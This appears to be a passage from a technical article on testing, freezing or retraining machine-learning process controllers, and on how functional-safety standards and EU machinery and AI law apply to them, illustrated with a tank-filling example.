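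Engineers can get evidence faster by testing the new version directly in the changed states. If it passes all of 300 randomly chosen tests there, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of such cases. If these cases arise once a week, that is at most one failure every 100 weeks on average, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Waiting for 300 such cases in service would take almost six years. Most of the tests would therefore have to run in a simulator, and the reliability of the bound would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

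Engineers can test a change directly only if they can list the states in which the controller now acts differently. They can do this for a patch that alters a few dozen cells, but a retrained network may act slightly differently in almost every state. If it does, they should restart the count of failure-free hours from zero.

### Frozen models and learning in service

A frozen model keeps the same weights while it is in service. To update it, engineers collect data, retrain a copy offline and release that copy as a new version. A model that learns in service adjusts its weights while it controls the process.

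The best argument for freezing a controller is that the version engineers tested is the one that runs. Each hour of service adds to that version's record, a replay can reproduce its actions, and engineers know which version to restore in a rollback. A faulty sensor can cause a bad action but can't change the controller, because the readings go through quarantine before anyone trains on them. The Yokkaichi accounts describe distinct versions of the controller, which suggests that the operators there work this way. If so, the controller's first full year is evidence that a frozen model can handle large seasonal changes when its training has covered a wide enough range of conditions.

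The best argument for letting a controller learn in service is that the process keeps changing after the controller is fixed. Suppose a catalyst loses 2% of its original activity every month, and a release takes eight months, including six months of operator approval. If a new version is trained on data from the start of that period, the catalyst's activity will have fallen by 16 percentage points by the version's first day of full use. For a controller that learns every day, the gap would be less than 0.1 points. Such a controller also learns from the real process in its current state, including the effects of its own latest actions, which a simulator may represent badly.

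Daily learning makes the evidence harder to interpret. Each version runs for only 24 hours, and a day without a failure gives an upper bound of about one failure every eight hours. One could argue that engineers should assess the update procedure instead of each version. If four years of daily updates, 1,460 in total, caused no dangerous failure, then at most about one update in 490 is harmful, with 95% confidence. That is one harmful update every 16 months, the same bound as for a frozen model that runs for four years without a dangerous failure.

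This reply depends on the next update resembling the earlier ones. It is least likely to do so when the process enters an unfamiliar condition or an intruder falsifies the readings, which is also when a bad update is most likely.

For plant safety, the Liaison Council's guidelines require tests before a reinforcement-learning controller starts operating, though the Council recognises that developers may expect to skip them and improve the controller in operation. If the controller keeps learning once it is operating, the tests cover only the version it started with.

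Engineers can also freeze the network and let the controller adjust only a few numbers within fixed limits. The tank's controller could keep its learned rule and continuously estimate the outflow, within a range of 0.4 to 0.5 m³ per minute. Before release, engineers test the controller with estimates across that range. If the estimate falls to 0.4, the controller holds it there and raises an alarm, because the outlet may be clogging.

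Alternatively, a copy of the controller can learn continuously in shadow mode while the frozen version runs the process. Engineers take a snapshot of the copy every month and put it through the release stages. This shortens training but not the later stages, and the copy learns only from actions that the frozen version chose.

If a few quantities account for most of the drift, adjusting only those is probably the best choice for a factory, because engineers can test the whole permitted range in advance. Letting the full network learn in service is easier to defend if the process changes quickly in ways that a few quantities cannot easily capture, and if a day of poor control costs little. Even then, the limits, the fallback and the interlock must not depend on anything the network learns.

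## What do standards, regulators and the law require?

Most of the precautions described so far are good engineering practice, and companies can choose which to adopt. Some become obligatory when a learned component protects people or could hurt them by failing. Functional-safety standards are formally voluntary, but contracts often require companies to follow them, and insurers and regulators often expect it. Product law is mandatory for anyone who sells a machine in the European Union or builds one there for their own use.

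### Safety software under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard behind the process-industry and machinery standards that use safety integrity levels. Under its part on software, developers write down what the safety function must do, design the software to do it, test each module against its specification and then validate the whole. They keep records that let an assessor trace every requirement to a test. After a change, they analyse what it could affect and repeat the work from the earliest affected stage. A neural network fits this process badly, because its behaviour comes from training data and no document specifies what each weight should do.

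The standard also rates individual techniques for each level. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Developers can still use a technique rated "not recommended", but they must justify it during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor.

The rating applies only to safety software that uses AI to decide how to respond to a fault. It would cover a program that rewrote the tank's interlock after a failure, but it doesn't cover a learned controller that sets the inflow from the ordinary control system, with an independent float switch as a backup.

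### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, gives a finer classification. One axis, the usage level, describes the AI's role. The right-hand column applies the levels to the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that shuts the inlet in place of the float switch |
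| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network that reports when the float switch seems to be sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that works out the interlock's trip height, which engineers then fix |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A program that suggests test cases for the interlock |
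| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller that sets the inflow |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated and controlled so that it has no effect on it | A sales forecast on an office computer |

ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned controller fits that description if the interlock has to act once a year, compared with once in 11 years under the old controller. Most learned controllers in factories therefore belong at level C, even if they have no access to the safety system. Running the controller in an isolated part of a computer doesn't move it to level D if it can still fill the tank to the float switch.

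The other axis has three classes. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can name the properties the AI needs and find methods that achieve them. In Class III, they can't do that either. A rule with a single weight, like the tank's inflow rule, could probably go in Class I. A small network with a proof covering every reachable state might go in Class II, and a large network retrained on a year of logs is closer to Class III.

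TR 5469 also warns that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the version engineers tested, and that frequent observations can crowd out rare but critical ones.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which cannot contain requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will be a technical specification, which can. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains the examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, and it still had to pass a further vote before publication.

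The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, states functional-safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition and includes rules for robots that share a space with people. The requirements apply to safety functions such as limiting the arm's speed or stopping it when someone comes too close. A neural network can therefore plan the arm's path while conventional functions limit the arm's speed and stop it. If the network determines whether a person is close enough to require a stop, it performs a safety function and has to meet those requirements.

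### Self-evolving machines in EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers both machines with at least one moving part and software sold separately to perform a safety function.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an assessment by an independent body. Two of them are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The regulation has 38 definitions, but it does not define "self-evolving". A safety function that adjusts its weights in service clearly qualifies, but companies can disagree about whether a network qualifies if the manufacturer fixed its weights before sale.

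The requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour include the following:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour could foreseeably change after the sale.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

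CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, an article from the European farm-machinery association, explains that the machine must store data describing each decision its safety software takes. A robot that logs one kilobyte a thousand times a second would produce about 31 terabytes in a full year. A manufacturer will therefore want to decide early which data count as describing a decision.

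The regulation also requires all machines, with or without learned components, to have a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software installed after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload. Both kinds of record are meant to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. They cover only safety software, so a site that wants to diagnose faults in an ordinary learned controller still has to keep its own fuller log.

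Manufacturers have asked for more time. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool industry association CECIMO, argues that the rules on software corruption and version logs are unclear and that the standards for them would not arrive until late 2026. Several associations also asked to postpone independent assessment of AI systems until at least two years after the European Commission finishes its guidance. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposes both delays. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a list updated in July 2026, contains no amendment granting either.

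### When a factory controller counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its technical duties on high-risk systems. A factory controller can become high-risk if it is a safety component, either of a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

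Most learned controllers optimise performance, so their status depends on the exception. Suppose the tank holds hot caustic soda and a failed controller would overfill it. With the float switch, the failure only triggers a shutdown and endangers nobody, but without it the failure could burn someone. The definition doesn't settle whether an assessor should take the switch into account. The Omnibus's recitals, which explain its purpose, say the old definition risked classifying more systems as high-risk than was justified, which favours counting the switch. But a developer who relies on that reading should record the reasoning and the evidence that the switch is independent.

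The European Union also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so few of the Act's articles now apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the duties without removing them, but notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

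The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four learned systems. The rules were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as heating supply, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. The EU said it delayed them because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

| Learned system | Probable status | AI duties apply from |
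|---|---|---|
| Controller that saves steam on a column, with independent interlocks | Not high-risk | – |
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person approaches | High-risk, under the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 for the rules on self-evolving behaviour, if it qualifies; by 2 August 2028 for the rest |
| Overpressure protection on a boiler that needs third-party assessment | High-risk, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
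| Safety component of a public heating network | High-risk, under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

Pressure equipment, such as a boiler, stayed in the part of the Act that applies in full, but machinery, such as a robot, did not. A company that makes both will have to follow two sets of rules for similar networks, at least until the Commission has written the machinery requirements.

### What the AI Act asks of a high-risk controller

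A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, spot substantial modifications and monitor the system in service. Both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a process that varies with the seasons. For example, if a boiler's controller performs badly in its second winter, the logs from the first may already have been deleted.

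The Act requires as much resilience as possible against errors and faults, and lists backup plans and redundancy as ways to achieve it. A fallback controller is one such backup. The Act sets no failure rate, so the SIL targets remain the only numerical targets for engineers to design to.

The Act's rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn in service. Developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. An inspection system that learns every night from the parts it accepted clearly falls under the rule if it is high-risk. The wording fits less well if engineers retrain the same system offline twice a year, although the missed defects would be just as damaging. In that case, the Act's rules on data quality still apply and require training data to be representative and as free of errors as possible.

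Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on any pretrained model they build on. The Omnibus confirms that a product meeting the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

After the sale, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A vendor whose controllers run at twenty sites therefore needs each site's cooperation, because most of the evidence is in the sites' logs.

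### When retraining makes a new product

EU law has three different tests for whether a change is big enough to start the legal process again.

Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Changes to a learning system that the provider described and assessed in advance are not substantial. This is an advantage for the design in which the tank's controller keeps a fixed rule and adjusts only its estimate of the outflow, between 0.4 and 0.5 m³ per minute. The provider can test that range once and declare it, but can't declare in advance what a fully retrained network will do.

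The Machinery Regulation's test for a substantial modification is harder to meet. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a retrained robot moves faster and now needs a new light curtain connected to its safety controls, the modification is substantial. It is not substantial if the existing curtain is sufficient, even if the robot trips that curtain more often.

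The AI Act has a separate test for older products. Its high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was in use before they took effect, unless its design changes significantly later. The Omnibus clarifies that the vendor can keep selling new units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. For the boiler, the cut-off date is 2 August 2028. A significant change after that date makes all the duties apply at once, including the assessment. This gives a vendor a reason to avoid retraining an old network even when drift has made retraining sensible. The text doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

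A site that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, list known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A factory that plans to retrain a purchased controller should look for such a statement before signing the contract.

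### Guidance from security agencies and from Japan

The December 2025 guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, but an ordinary factory could follow most of it, including its advice on protecting operating data.

Its main advice on control is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The word "limit" still leaves room for AI to control a robot arm, whose movements nobody could approve one by one. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes of state to decide when a person steps in. For example, an operator could approve the arm's switch from one task to another, while the speed limit and the protective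 stop cover the movements in between.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the AI's performance or safety falls too low, though the agencies don't give specific values. For the tank, engineers might switch to the PID controller when the level passes 3.75 m, or when the learned controller has for a week used more energy than the PID controller normally does. The energy threshold would detect a learned controller that is still safe but no longer useful. Before adopting AI at all, operators should check whether an established technology already meets the need.

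The agencies warn against using language models to make safety decisions because the models tend to invent plausible but false information. "Safety" in the guidance means functional safety, so the warning covers a model that switches on protective functions, as in Alhazmi's simulation. A model that summarises alarms leaves the decision to the operator, but a false summary could still lead the operator to a wrong one. CISA and its partners also want sites to add each new way the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing the AI, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

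Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety, from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries, are also voluntary, but they explain in more detail how to build the evidence. They distinguish three levels of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve at the site, such as fewer overflows. External quality is what the learned component must do to achieve that, such as keeping the level below 3.8 m. Internal quality covers the properties that developers can check directly, including whether the training data contain enough examples of clogged outlets and whether the model's output stays stable when its inputs change slightly. A team that finds a gap in the training data can then trace which of the site's requirements it puts at risk. The EU's rules require similar evidence but leave much of the method to standards that don't exist yet.

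### Should a learned component ever perform a safety function?

The strict view is that learned components should be kept out of safety functions. Engineers can't specify a neural network in the way IEC 61508 calls for, and ISO/IEC note that some safety standards forbid AI outright. Service records can't make up for the missing specification, because showing that a controller meets the SIL 1 limit takes about 34 years of operation without a failure. The strict view has no drawback for the tank, because a float switch works better there than any network.

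The case for allowing learned components is strongest where no simple device can do the job. A camera with a neural network can tell a person from a pallet and see someone already inside the robot's cell, whereas a light curtain only detects that something has crossed a line. EU law allows such components in principle but requires an independent assessment of them. ISO/IEC also see the value of AI in new ways of reducing risk.

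The two sides mostly disagree about how much credit the neural network should get in the safety calculation. Suppose a light curtain misses one entry in 1,000, and a camera-based network, whose failures are independent of the curtain's, catches nine in ten of those misses. Together they miss one in 10,000. If the network can only add stops and never cancel one, it can't make the curtain miss more entries, though false stops will reduce production.

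Adding the camera becomes dangerous when the company uses it to justify a cheaper curtain that misses one entry in 100. The pair is still calculated to miss only one in 1,000, the same as the good curtain alone. But if dust and new work clothes reduce the camera's catch rate to 50%, the pair misses one in 200, five times as many as the good curtain.

Modest credit is also much easier to support with tests. To show with 95% confidence that the camera catches at least 90% of entries, engineers need 29 random trials without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99.9%, they need about 3,000. Every trial has to resemble real conditions in the cell. A reasonable rule for now is to add learned components as an extra layer without relaxing the conventional ones, and to give them credit only where no conventional device could do the job. Even then, engineers should freeze the version that performs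 the safety function, because learning in service would invalidate the trials.

### The rules applied to one retrained controller

Suppose a European site has retrained the tank's controller to fill more gently above 3.5 m. The tank is open and holds hot caustic soda. The controller sets the inflow, and a separate float switch at 3.95 m closes a second valve.

The functional-safety work starts with the switch, even though it is unchanged, because usage level C concerns how often the new controller will need it. Suppose the safety calculation assumed one demand on the switch every 11 years, but limited closed-loop use suggests two a year. If the switch fails once in 100 demands, an overflow can now be expected about every 50 years instead of every 1,100. In that case, the engineers must improve the controller or the interlock before full release.

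Under EU law, the controller is probably not high-risk, because it optimises filling and the switch handles its failures. The AI Act's rules on logs, feedback loops and monitoring therefore don't apply, though the site must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The pump that feeds the tank is a machine, but gentler filling needs no new guard, so the retraining is not a substantial modification. The engineers record this reasoning with the release, along with the version numbers and the thresholds for returning to PID control.

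If the site removed the float switch and let the network close the second valve, the network would move to usage level A1. Under IEC 61508, the site would then have to show that the network meets a SIL target, which it almost certainly couldn't do. The AI Act might still not classify the network as high-risk. The Act defines that category by product laws and listed uses, so a dangerous arrangement can fall outside it. In this case, an open tank isn't pressure equipment, caustic soda doesn't burn, and the site doesn't supply water or energy to the public. The site would still have its general duty to protect workers, and an inspector would probably judge that duty by the functional-safety standards the site had ignored.
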